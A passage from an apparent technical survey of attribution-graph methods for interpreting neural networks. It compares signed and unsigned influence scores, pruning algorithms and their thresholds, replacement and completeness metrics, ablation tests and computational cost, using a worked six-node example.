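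However, a signed sum can hide two large effects that oppose each other. Suppose the weight from f2 to f3 were −0.75 instead of −1. Then f3 would be 6 − 3 = 3 and y would be 3 + 3 = 6. Feature f2 would add 3 to y directly and subtract 3 through f3, for a total effect of zero. That total is correct, since removing f2 would leave y at 6. But f2 supplies half of y's input and halves the activation of f3, so an explanation without f2 would misdescribe the computation. It would also omit that y depends entirely on f2 once f3 is off. The unsigned score of f2 would be 0.67, the highest of the three features.

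Signed shares also make it hard to select nodes by their cumulative share of influence. In the original example, f1 accounts for 120% of y, and a running total over several nodes can pass 100% and come back down. This makes it unclear what keeping the nodes that cover 80% of the influence would mean. Unsigned scores avoid this problem because they can only add to the total.

The drawback of unsigned scores is that they count canceling contributions as much as reinforcing ones. If a logit receives 50, −50 and 5, the first two inputs together get more than 95% of the walks, and the third gets less than 5% even though its value equals the net total. Unsigned scores also don't show the direction of an effect. *CRaFT* (2026), for example, sums absolute edge values over paths to find the features behind a model's refusals. The sum can identify a feature as important to refusal, but we need other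 evidence to know whether the feature promotes or suppresses refusal.

We could also keep two totals per node. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass through a ReLU network as a two-player game in which the sizes of the weights govern the moves and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each neuron gets one nonnegative total per player, and the gradient is their difference. Unlike A, the game keeps the overall size of the weights as a multiplier at every step.

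For f2 in the original example, the two totals are 0.75 and 1, and their difference is −0.25. Multiplied by f2's activation of 4, the totals become 3 in favor of y and 4 against it, which shows both the opposing routes and the net effect. But these totals have no upper limit, and in a deep graph with trillions of paths, both could be far larger than their difference.

### Setting negative edges to zero

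CAGE, a method from Walker and Ewetz's *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), discards negative edges and rescales the rest instead of taking absolute values. The nodes of its graph are the tokens of the prompt and the response. Each edge measures how much an earlier token influenced the prediction of a later one, and any standard attribution method can be used to compute it. When a model reasons step by step, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through sentences the model has already written, and scores for the prompt's direct influence miss this indirect effect.

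CAGE replaces negative entries with zero, rescales each row to sum to 1 and computes A(I − A)^-1. This equals (I − A)^-1 − I, since both are the sum A + A² + A³ + .... Walks end at prompt tokens, so the prompt's scores for any one generated token sum to 1.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. For math problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this fraction in 17 of 20 cases. With scores from deleting sentences on Qwen 3 4B, it rose from 0.19 to 0.44. With integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.160 to 0.151.

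They also deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in all 120 comparisons, though some differences were as small as 0.001. This is good evidence for including indirect paths, but it doesn't show how to treat negative ones.

In the six-node example, zeroing the edge from f2 to f3 leaves f1 as f3's only input. The scores become 0.6 for f2 and 0.4 each for f1 and f3. f1 and f3 also tie when we remove them, but f2 still comes first, and the graph no longer shows that it suppresses f3. A feature that acts only by suppression would get a score of zero. Zeroing also loses chains of two inhibitory steps. If one feature suppresses a second that suppresses the answer, the first promotes the answer, but zeroing deletes both edges.

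Walker and Ewetz set negative entries to zero because, they argue, negative values would lead to unstable magnitudes, alternating signs and cancellation. Alternating signs are not necessarily a fault, though, because a linear model needs them to represent the inhibition of an inhibitor. The growth in magnitude has more to do with scaling. In one of their examples, removing the row scaling alone made the values explode, even with all negative entries still set to zero.

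The rule of following only positive contributions is older than attribution graphs. *Playing the Network Backward* identifies it with Excitation Backprop, a 2018 method that amounts to the same kind of random walk. The rule belongs to a family that multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, where each group sums to 1 and α − β = 1. Zeroing the negative edges corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. The signed shares of f3, 3 and −2, correspond to α = 3 and β = 2. The family uses the same α and β at every node, whereas N in effect sets them for each node according to how much its inputs cancel.

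### Signed scores for neurons

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs. It traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, so its graphs need no error nodes. A neuron's score is its activation times the derivative of the sum of the top five logits, computed in a backward pass with the nonlinearities frozen. This is a modified version of the backward sweep described earlier.

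The change applies to the MLPs in Llama models, where each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. Crediting each factor with the whole product would count the product twice, as with attention scores, so the method halves the gradient at every such product. The contributions then add up to the logits. But if an earlier neuron feeds only one of the two factors, the method credits it with half the effect that changing it would have on the product.

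The method keeps neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of the summed logits, which excludes every neuron with a negative total effect, however large. In the six-node example, this would remove f2, and f3 would receive 6 instead of 2 in the remaining graph. Effects can also cancel between logits. A neuron that raises one of the five logits by 3 and lowers another by 3 scores zero, even though it can change which token is more probable.

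This scoring method has done well in tests on unmodified models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly while the other neurons stayed at their average activations. Integrated gradients selected neurons less well and needed ten backward passes instead of one.

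An edge's score is its signed share of the target's activation multiplied by the target's total effect on the output. In the example, the edge from f1 to f3 would get 3 × 2 = 6 and the edge from f2 to f3 would get −2 × 2 = −4. Ranking edges by absolute value keeps strong inhibitory edges, provided the neurons at both ends are also kept. Scores that measured only direct effects gave better circuits than scores that also included routes through other neurons. One likely reason is that including those routes counts the same route in several edges.

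ADAG also automatically groups neurons with similar roles. It compares their effects on each logit separately and never treats opposite effects as similar, because a group containing both would respond weakly to an intervention. With 64 groups on questions about state capitals, 0.0% of the pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

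### Cancellation when positions are merged

Opposing effects can cancel when nodes are merged, even if the score is unsigned. In their graphs of an image generator, Mazur and colleagues start with a separate node for each position where a feature contributes. To make the graphs readable, they merge each feature's nodes by adding the signed direct effects, and only then take absolute values.

Merging a feature's contributions across positions before taking absolute values can give different shares than merging them after. Suppose one feature contributes 5 to a target from one position and −4 from another, and a second feature contributes 1. If we merge first, both features contribute 1 and each gets a share of 0.5. If we take absolute values first, the features contribute 9 and 1, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

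The merged value is the right one for predicting the effect of changing a feature at every position, which is how Mazur and colleagues usually intervene. But it can mislead us about which part of the image supports the target. To reduce this risk, they merge only after building the graph, since a feature whose effects cancel might otherwise never enter it. They also keep a map of where each feature is active, though the map shows activations rather than contributions, so it can't show on its own that a feature helps in one place and hurts in another. They judged that cancellation was not the main limitation for the targets they studied.

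They select nodes by unsigned influence but use signed shares to report how much of a target the final graph explains. For 35 targets among the features that process the text, other features account for an average of 84% of the target's input and error nodes for 3.5%. For 51 targets among the features that process the image, the averages are 46% and 30%. The rest comes from the original model's inputs and whatever the tracing and pruning left out. Because errors can cancel one another, the 3.5% is their net contribution, and individual errors can be larger.

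### Tests of signed and unsigned scores

Ameisen and colleagues compared the unsigned score with a feature's activation and with its direct effect on the logit, but not with a signed path sum. When they tested influence between features, they took the absolute value of the measured change because the score has no sign. The available comparisons of signed and unsigned scores come from related methods.

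Walker and Ewetz compared three versions of CAGE on 100 questions that require several steps of reasoning: the standard version, one that sets negative entries to zero without rescaling the rows, and one that uses the raw signed scores. The table gives results from a version of the deletion test that also accounts for the size of the scores. Lower values are better.

| Model and attribution method | Zeroed and rescaled | Zeroed only | Raw signed |
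|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, deleting sentences | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × gradients | 0.444 | 0.441 | 0.451 |
| Qwen 3 14B, deleting sentences | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 3 14B, attention × gradients | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

They conclude that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse, but the table supports this only for the scores from deleting sentences. The last two columns differ only in whether they include negative values, and the gap is small in three of the four rows. On the simpler deletion test, for Qwen 3 14B with deleted sentences, the signed version did slightly better than the version with negative values set to zero (0.180 against 0.183).

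The experiment also doesn't test the most informative alternative, which is to divide signed scores by each target's net input, as in N. The raw version multiplies unscaled numbers along each path, much like the product of direct effects that came to 48 in the six-node example. But for scores from deleting sentences, it isn't clear what the net input would be, because the effects of separate deletions need not sum to any meaningful total.

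Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied how the signs of edge scores affect which edges between attention heads and MLPs are selected. Each score estimates how much an edge helps (positive) or hurts (negative) the model on a task. When the goal is to match the full model, the benchmark they used ranks edges by absolute value, because the full model includes harmful edges too. They found that this can select too many negative edges, so they required a minimum proportion of positive ones, tuned for each model and task.

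On the validation data, the distance from the full model's behavior fell in three of six cases and rose in the other three. The largest relative improvement was for GPT-2, whose distance fell from 0.041 to 0.022 on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something.

When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 on that task were positive in some samples and negative in others, as were 6.5% of the edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. In an attribution graph of a single prompt, the frozen model determines the sign of each edge exactly, but these results are a reason for caution about averaging signed scores over many prompts.

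Ranking by absolute value may do the most harm when the graph is very small. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), some circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges performed worse than a model with every edge corrupted. With 128 edges, the circuit from an adversarially trained model scored −0.09, where 0 is the score of the fully corrupted model. The paper suggests that these circuits included harmful edges because their absolute scores were large, but it leaves a signed ranking to future work. The six-node example shows how this could happen. If we keep f2, which has the highest unsigned score of the three features, and drop f1, which has the lowest, f3 receives −4 and switches off.

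## Pruning attribution graphs by indirect influence

Ameisen and colleagues use unsigned influence to decide which parts of an attribution graph to show, although it can be a misleading measure of a feature's effect on the output. They want a subgraph that is small enough to read but keeps the main routes from the prompt to the output. Their algorithm removes the least influential nodes, recomputes influence in the remaining graph, and then removes the least influential edges.

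### The two passes

The steps are:

1. Build the matrix A of absolute shares.
2. Compute the influence matrix (I − A)^-1 − I.
3. Average the rows of this matrix that belong to logits, weighting each row by its token's probability. This gives one influence score per node.
4. Rank the nodes by score and keep them from the top down until they account for 80% of the sum of all scores.
5. Compute A and the influence scores again for the remaining graph, and give the edge from s to t the score A[t, s] × (influence of t).
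6. Rank the edges by score and keep them from the top down until they account for 98% of the sum.

A logit has no outgoing edges, so it has no influence in the matrix. For step 5, the algorithm sets each logit's influence to the probability of its token.

An edge's score is the probability that the backward random walk crosses it. To cross the edge from s to t, the walk must reach t and then step to s, which it does with probability A[t, s]. The walk can reach s only by crossing an edge that leaves s, so the scores of those edges add up to the influence of s. Pruning therefore ranks first nodes and then edges by the same quantity.

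The 80% threshold is a share of the summed node scores, not of the logit. A walk that passes through four nodes adds to four scores, so with a single logit, the scores sum to the average number of steps in a walk. Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds correspond only very roughly to percentages of the total influence on the logits. They chose the values by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a graph that people can interpret.

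The printed pseudocode would not produce these results, because its misplaced logit weights give every node a score of zero. The node pass then divides these zeros by their sum, which is also zero, so no node meets the threshold. The edge pass would fail less visibly, because it sets the logits' scores separately. Edges that lead directly into a logit would survive, and all others would be removed. The written description has the right order, since it averages the rows that belong to logits.

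The pseudocode also applies the two thresholds differently. It keeps nodes only while their cumulative share is at most 80%, so it drops the node that crosses the threshold, but it keeps the edge that crosses 98%. This difference hardly matters in a graph with thousands of nodes. However, logits have a score of zero, which would put them last in the node ranking, so a working version has to exempt them from pruning.

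The documentation for *circuit-tracer*, a library released by Anthropic, lists the same default pruning thresholds, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. Users can change both, and the example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 0.95 for edges.

### Pruning the six-node example

The influence scores of the five nodes that feed y sum to 2.4:

| Node | Influence on y | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
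| e | 0.81 | 34% |
| f2 | 0.76 | 65% |
| f3 | 0.40 | 82% |
| f1 | 0.24 | 92% |
| r | 0.19 | 100% |

The first three nodes cover 80% of the influence, so pruning removes f1 and r from the graph. The rule as printed would also remove f3. But removing f1 from the model lowers y by 2, as much as removing f3 does.

With f1 and r gone, the second pass rescales the shares that remain. Now e supplies all of f2's visible input, and f2 supplies all of f3's. The edge scores change accordingly:

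| Edge | Score in the full graph | Score after node pruning |
|---|---|---|
| e → f1 | 0.24 | removed |
| e → f2 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| r → f2 | 0.19 | removed |
| f1 → f3 | 0.24 | removed |
| f2 → f3 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| f2 → y | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| f3 → y | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All four remaining edges survive the 98% threshold. In the pruned graph, f3 is active although its only input, f2, suppresses it. The rescaled shares alone make f2 appear to fully explain f3, but a reader who checks the sign of the edge will notice that something is missing.

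The kept nodes account for 82% of the summed influence, but only 57% of the walks stay on them from start to finish. Another 24% pass through f1, and 19% end at r. The difference can be larger in deep graphs, because pruning any node on a path breaks it. If a path runs through five nodes and each has an independent 90% chance of being kept, the whole path has a 59% chance of remaining intact.

We also can't run the pruned graph as a small model. If we set f1 and r to zero, f2 falls to 3, f3 switches off, and y is 2.25 instead of 5. To reproduce the original output, we would have to add the removed nodes' contributions back as constants, as the local replacement model does with the transcoders' errors.

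### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and embeddings rather than errors. The replacement score is the embeddings' influence on the logits divided by the combined influence of embeddings and errors. It equals the probability that the backward walk ends at an embedding, which is 0.81 in the example.

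The completeness score is computed from the inputs to every node instead of from whole paths. It is the fraction of those inputs that come from features or embeddings, weighted by each target's influence on the logits. Equivalently, it is the share of the total edge score on edges that don't start at an error node. In the example, only r → f2 starts at an error node, and its score is 0.19 out of a total of 2.4, so the completeness score is 1 − 0.19/2.4 = 0.92.

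Completeness gives partial credit for a path that passes through several features before it reaches an error. Replacement gives none. The two scores are related, because a walk ends as soon as it reaches an error and so crosses at most one edge from an error node. If L is the average number of steps in a walk, then

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / L.

The quantity 1 − completeness is therefore the chance that a step picked at random from all the steps of all walks leads to an error node.

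This helps to explain a comparison that Ameisen and colleagues give for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both graphs use transcoders with 10 million features in total and the default pruning:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. By the formula, an average walk takes about 2.0 steps in the cross-layer graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph. The chance of an error at each step is similar, 20% against 22%, but the per-layer walk has about one more step in which an error can occur. A graph with the per-layer error rate and the cross-layer path length would have a replacement score of about 0.57, so shorter paths account for most of the difference between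 these two graphs.

Shorter paths are an advantage only if the model doesn't use the longer ones, and neither score measures whether it does. The cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table made no reconstruction errors, so its graph would get the maximum score of 1 on both.

Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores of unpruned graphs over a set of ordinary text passages. Switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

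Matching the original model's predictions more closely doesn't necessarily raise the replacement score. In a joint report by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs would predict the same tokens as the original. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell too, from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoders' average reconstruction error stayed about the same. The researchers suggest they may have put too little weight on reconstruction during fine-tuning.

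### Scoring a graph after pruning

Pruning makes both scores misleading unless we account for what it removed. In the example, the pruned and rescaled graph has no error node left, so every walk ends at e. Both scores would therefore rise to 1, even though the graph explains less than before.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting removed nodes as errors. Lindsey and colleagues describe adding each removed node's contributions to the error node at the same layer and token position before taking absolute values. If we remove f1 this way, the 6 that f1 contributed to f3 comes from an error node instead, and every walk that would have passed through f1 ends at that error node. The replacement score falls from 0.81 to 0.57, and the completeness score from 0.92 to 0.80.

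Adding the contributions before taking absolute values can make the loss look smaller than it is. If two removed features at the same layer and position contributed 5 and −4 to the same target, the error node receives only 1. The error node then has a much smaller share of the target's input than the two features had, and the pruned graph may even score higher than the full one.

### How far the graph shrinks

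With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, though these fractions depend on prompt length. They report that completeness falls by about 20%. If the surviving nodes were as densely connected as the rest, removing nine tenths of the nodes would by itself leave about a hundredth of the edges, and the edge pass would account for the remaining factor of five. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers have to group nodes and pick out the paths that interest them.

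They give the following figures for a prompt in which the model has to complete the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04. Removing 28 nodes, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default of 0.80 is well into the range where each removed node noticeably lowers completeness, and these figures give no reason to prefer it to 0.85 or 0.90. For this prompt, someone willing to read 137 nodes instead of 55 would gain 0.13 in completeness.

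We can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 Small, using cross-layer transcoders trained to different levels of sparsity and graphs pruned to different degrees. For a given number of features in the final graph, combining the approaches gave the best replacement scores. They recommend training the transcoder to use 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. This is probably because training has to limit features across all text, whereas pruning can choose the ones that matter for a particular prompt.

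### Tests against ablation

Ranking by influence makes sense only if nodes with high scores have large effects in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by setting each feature to zero in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Indirect influence correlated best with the size of this change, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. The correlations use logarithms of both quantities, so they show whether influence predicts the effect's order of magnitude, not its exact size.

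This supports using path sums, because influence includes the multi-step paths that a direct edge leaves out. However, the test did not include signed scores.

A second test compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first. The researchers ablated a feature and recorded the change in each later feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman rank correlation between influence and effect averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

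The ablation method limits what we can conclude from the figure. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the experimenter has to choose which layers to remove it from. In the pair test, Ameisen and colleagues removed it only from the layer where it reads and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary. Within that range, they hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values, so no effect can pass from one MLP to another until the range ends. Beyond the range, the original MLPs run freely and can respond to the change, but the experiment no longer removes what the feature writes there. The influence score covers everything the feature writes at any layer, and this mismatch probably lowers the correlation.

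Two other aspects of the test probably raise the correlation. The experiments keep attention patterns fixed, just as the graph does, so they can't detect influence that acts by changing those patterns. They are also almost certain to confirm direct edges, so pairs whose influence comes mainly from a direct edge are weak evidence for the path sum. The overall correlation combines these pairs with pairs connected only through other features. A separate correlation for pairs without a direct edge would be a better test of the path sum.

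Twenty prompts is also a small sample. Each prompt supplies many pairs, but those pairs share the same text and attention patterns, and many of the same features. The average is therefore little help in judging how much the correlation varies between kinds of prompt.

Mazur and colleagues found similar correlations in the image generator FLUX.1. For 30 target features, they compared influence with the effects of ablation in the original model and got average Spearman correlations of 0.66 to 0.69, depending on how much of each graph they had computed. The similar results from two groups, one studying text and the other images, suggest that influence is a usable guide for ranking features. But correlations of this size still allow errors like the one with f1, where a feature with a low score has a large effect.

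None of these tests ablates together all the nodes that pruning would discard. Ablating one feature may have little effect because another feature has the same role, and pruning could remove both. To test a pruned graph as a whole, we would have to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the output remains.

### Dependence on the threshold

Changing the threshold can change the explanation as well as the size of the graph. In the six-node example, a node threshold of 60% keeps only e and f2, so the graph looks like a simple chain from the input to the output. At 80%, f3 also appears, but the only input shown for it suppresses it. At 90%, f1 appears too, and we can see why f3 is on.

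Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes pruning the same graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds and reporting the edges that survive every time. If each combination is stricter than the last on both thresholds, the edges common to all of them are just those kept by the strictest, and the procedure adds nothing. Parekh therefore combines a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold and vice versa, for example 0.6 for nodes with 0.99 for edges, and 0.9 for nodes with 0.95 for edges.

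Across nine such combinations, two pruned graphs of the same prompt shared on average about a third of their combined edges, both in Gemma-2-2B (50 prompts) and in Llama-3.2-1B (20 prompts). Parekh chose the combinations to differ, so two researchers with ordinary settings would disagree less than this suggests, but many individual edges do depend on the settings. Only about one in 40 of the edges that appeared in at least one of the nine graphs appeared in all of them.

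Parekh also tested whether these stable circuits affect the model's output. He took the activations of a circuit's nodes from one prompt, inserted them into another prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output logits moved toward the first answer. On 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4 for the stable circuit and 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Inserting the nodes from all the pruned graphs together gave a shift of 34.2, so the stable circuit's shift was 57% as large.

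In a third comparison, nodes chosen to match the stable circuit in influence produced a shift of only 1.6, less than random nodes did. If influence predicted these effects well, the matched nodes should have produced about as large a shift as the stable circuit. The match may have been poor, since the stable circuit contains many of the most influential nodes and leaves few comparable ones. If the match was good, influence is a weaker guide to this kind of intervention than the ablation tests suggest. In a separate analysis, the correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

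Stability across thresholds is limited confirmation, because all the pruned graphs come from the same transcoders, frozen attention and unsigned matrix. In the example, the edge from f1 to f3 is missing at 60% and 80%, so it would count as unstable under this method, although f3 can't be active without it. Parekh's tests also used short factual questions and models with only one or two billion parameters.

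### Pruning by stream or by layer

Mazur and colleagues adapted the algorithm to FLUX.1, which processes text and image in two separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains a single feature instead of a set of logits, so there are no probabilities to average over. Their main change is to apply the 80% and 98% thresholds to each stream separately. Text features are concentrated in the early layers, and image features dominate the late ones. If both streams were ranked together, pruning could remove a whole group of layers from one stream even though those layers take part in the computation.

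They also never remove error nodes, because otherwise a reader couldn't tell how much the transcoders had failed to explain. In the six-node example, this would keep r, but f1 would still be pruned because e, f2 and f3 account for 89% of the influence once r is left out of the total.

Their pruning reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, much less than the pruning of Ameisen and colleagues. But it starts from an already compact graph, because they first merge each feature's nodes across positions. For features that process the image, the average graph shrinks from 10,640 nodes to 888 after merging and to 337 after pruning. Graphs for text features start out smaller but end up larger, with a median of 493 nodes after pruning, compared with 310 for image features. Influence in the text stream is spread more evenly, so it takes more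 nodes to account for 80% of it.

As a check, Mazur and colleagues sum the direct contributions to the target and compare the total with the target's actual input, excluding biases. Pruning raises the average discrepancy from 7.9% to 12.4% for image features and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text features. This is a modest loss, but the check covers only the last step of each path. In the six-node example, the direct contributions to y still sum to 3 + 2 = 5 after pruning, so the discrepancy would be zero even though f3 has lost its only positive input.

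We could go further and apply the threshold to each layer separately. In the example, f1 and f2 are in the same layer, and f2 has 76% of that layer's influence. This is less than 80%, so f1 would stay, and the graph would show what activates f3. But every layer would then keep some features, including layers that barely affect the output. A layer that 1% of the walks pass through would get as much detail as one that nearly all of them pass through.

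### Disconnected nodes and groups of nodes

A node can remain after the first pass but lose its connection to the output. Suppose an embedding sends all its influence through 50 features, each with a score of 0.02. If all 50 features fall below the threshold, the first pass removes them but keeps the embedding, which has a score of 1. When the second pass recomputes the influence, the embedding's score drops to zero.

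Other methods remove such leftovers explicitly. Liu and colleagues first prune edges, using a cumulative threshold on the total attribution over direct and indirect paths, and then delete every node that no longer has an outgoing edge. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, uses graphs with one node for each layer and token position. After pruning, it keeps only the part of each graph still connected to the target.

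Influence also measures how much a group of features contributes. Hanna and Ameisen measured the proportion of influence from the prompt to the logits that passes through features for a planned word, such as "accountant" when the next word should be "an". They selected these features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts.

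Adding up the influence scores of such a group can count a walk more than once, because a walk can pass through several members. In the six-node example, f2 and f3 have scores of 0.76 and 0.40, which add up to 1.16, more than the total of 1 for all walks. To count each walk once, we can set the group's rows in A to zero, so that a walk stops at the first member it reaches, then recompute the scores and add them up. For f2 and f3 this gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, as it should, because every walk from y passes through at least one of them.

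Hanna and Ameisen found that more of the influence passed through planning features when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to. For "a", the more common article, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, even though there were about as many planning features. The share of influence passing through these features was never large, which they consider unsurprising because much of the influence probably runs through features that detect the need for an article and so promote both "a" and "an".

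Unsigned influence on several logits gives full credit even to features that don't help to choose between the candidates. One remedy is to trace the difference between two logits instead of the logits themselves, which *circuit-tracer* supports and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* does. A feature that adds 3 to both "a" and "an" then has a direct effect of 3 − 3 = 0 on the target, and pruning keeps it only if it affects the difference through other features.

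## Computational cost when the nodes are features

Pruning needs a graph to start from, and building that graph usually costs far more than summing its paths.

### Finding the edges

One backward pass through the frozen model gives every edge into a single target node. Ameisen and colleagues report that the compute needed for a graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and that the backward passes account for most of it. Compute grows faster than linearly with prompt length. Doubling the prompt length gives about twice as many active features and doubles the number of tokens each pass has to cover, so the compute roughly quadruples.

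Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore has about 4,700 active features and needs about as many backward passes. The passes are independent, so software can run many at once. *circuit-tracer* runs 256 at a time by default, according to the documentation by Hanna and colleagues. Batching uses the GPU more fully but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

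After each pass, the software still has to multiply the gradient by the vectors that earlier features write. This takes little compute if only active features are included. Mazur and colleagues include every feature in the dictionary, 49,152 for each layer and stream, at every position. For a target in the last of their 16 layers, this takes about 3.5 trillion multiplications, and they identify this step, rather than the backward pass, as the main use of compute.

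### Summing the paths

Once we know the edges, there are several ways to sum over the paths into one output. The table compares them for the six-node example and for a graph with 4,700 nodes:

| Method | Multiplications | Six nodes | 4,700 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every path | at least one per path of two or more edges | 9 paths | far more than 10^14 paths |
| Invert I − A | about n³ | 216 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
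| Solve for one row | about n²/2 | 15 | 1.1 × 10^7 |
| Sweep over the edges | one per edge | 7 | about 5.5 × 10^6 |

The figure for listing paths is a loose lower bound, since a hundred features at a single token position already gave more than 10^14 paths in the earlier example. Inverting the matrix takes much less work but computes the influence of every node on every other. Solving for one row computes only the influence on the chosen output, using the fact that the matrix is triangular once we sort the nodes.

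The backward sweep also skips pairs of nodes without an edge. An edge can exist only if the source is in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position. Each condition rules out about half of all pairs, which leaves about n²/4, or 5.5 million, edges. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues report that graphs for short prompts can have millions of edges. Attribution graphs are quite dense before pruning, so the sweep saves only a factor of two over the triangular solve.

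To compare these figures with the computation needed for the edges, suppose each backward pass goes through 200 million parameters. The whole model can be much larger, because the pass skips the MLPs and the parts of attention that compute the patterns. With one multiplication per parameter and token, a pass over 20 tokens takes 4 billion multiplications, and 4,700 passes take about 1.9 × 10^13. That is 180 times as many as the inversion takes and more than three million times as many as the sweep takes.

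Finding the edges and running the sweep both take a number of multiplications that grows with the square of the prompt length, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on the length. The number for inverting the matrix grows with the cube. At 1,000 tokens, finding the edges takes only 3.6 times as many multiplications as inversion, and beyond about 3,600 tokens inversion would take more. Real running times also depend on memory traffic and on how well the software uses the GPU.

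Matrix inversion also takes little of the total time in practice for the image-generator graphs of Mazur and colleagues. Their algorithm inverts a matrix of at most 1,000 rows in each of about 20 rounds. All the inversions together take about five billion multiplications, which a GPU can do in a fraction of a second. A graph takes 30 to 60 minutes on one H100, a data-center GPU, with a median of 40 minutes, including the experiments that check the graph.

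### Pruning needs one row

A node's influence score is a weighted average over the rows of the influence matrix that belong to logits. We can take this average before solving instead of after. Let p be a row vector with each logit's probability in that logit's place and 0 elsewhere. Then solve

v(I − A) = p

and subtract p from v. The result holds the influence scores of all nodes. Ten logits cost no more than one, because p combines them from the start.

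The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues computes the full inverse and then multiplies it by the logit weights. A comment in the code calls the inverse a more efficient way to compute A + A² + A³ and so on. That may be true if the alternative is to multiply whole matrices, but we can also multiply the vector by the matrix again and again:

pA + (pA)A + ((pA)A)A + ...

Each vector-matrix product takes at most n² multiplications, where n is the number of nodes, and the series ends once it reaches the length of the longest path. In the 18-layer research model, 18 products are enough. With 4,700 nodes, they take about 4 × 10^8 multiplications, some 260 times fewer than inversion. This is more arithmetic than a triangular solve, but a GPU can compute every entry of a product in parallel.

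Hanna and colleagues state that *circuit-tracer* prunes with the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, but their paper doesn't specify whether the library explicitly computes the inverse. The choice makes little difference to users. With the default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, the matrix takes up 225 MB and inverting it takes about 4 × 10^11 multiplications, which is much less computation than 7,500 backward passes.

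We need the full inverse only to compute the influence between every pair of nodes, as in the test that compared each feature's influence on every later feature with the effect of ablating it.

### When a single backward pass is enough

We can get every node's signed total effect without computing any edges. Finding edges requires stopping the backward pass at each transcoder feature. If we instead let it continue through the active features, with their gates fixed, a single pass from the logit gives the derivative of the logit with respect to every feature, summed over all paths. In the six-node example, these derivatives are the last row of the backward-sweep table, and we can compute the total effects and signed shares from them.

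At each layer, the gradient has one vector per token position, each as wide as the residual stream. The dot product of this vector with the vector a feature writes gives that feature's derivative. We then add the feature's reading vector, scaled by that derivative, to the gradient. The gradient therefore carries the combined effect of all later features without separating it into edges, so the calculation needs no matrix over pairs of features.

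*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a similar approach to a different problem, estimating how much each training example affected a model's behavior. The exact formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which takes on the order of p³ operations for p parameters. Researchers therefore multiply vectors by the matrix without constructing it, and one method, LiSSA, sums the first terms of a Neumann series. Cutting off that series leaves an error, whereas the series for an attribution graph can be summed exactly because only finitely many of its terms are nonzero.

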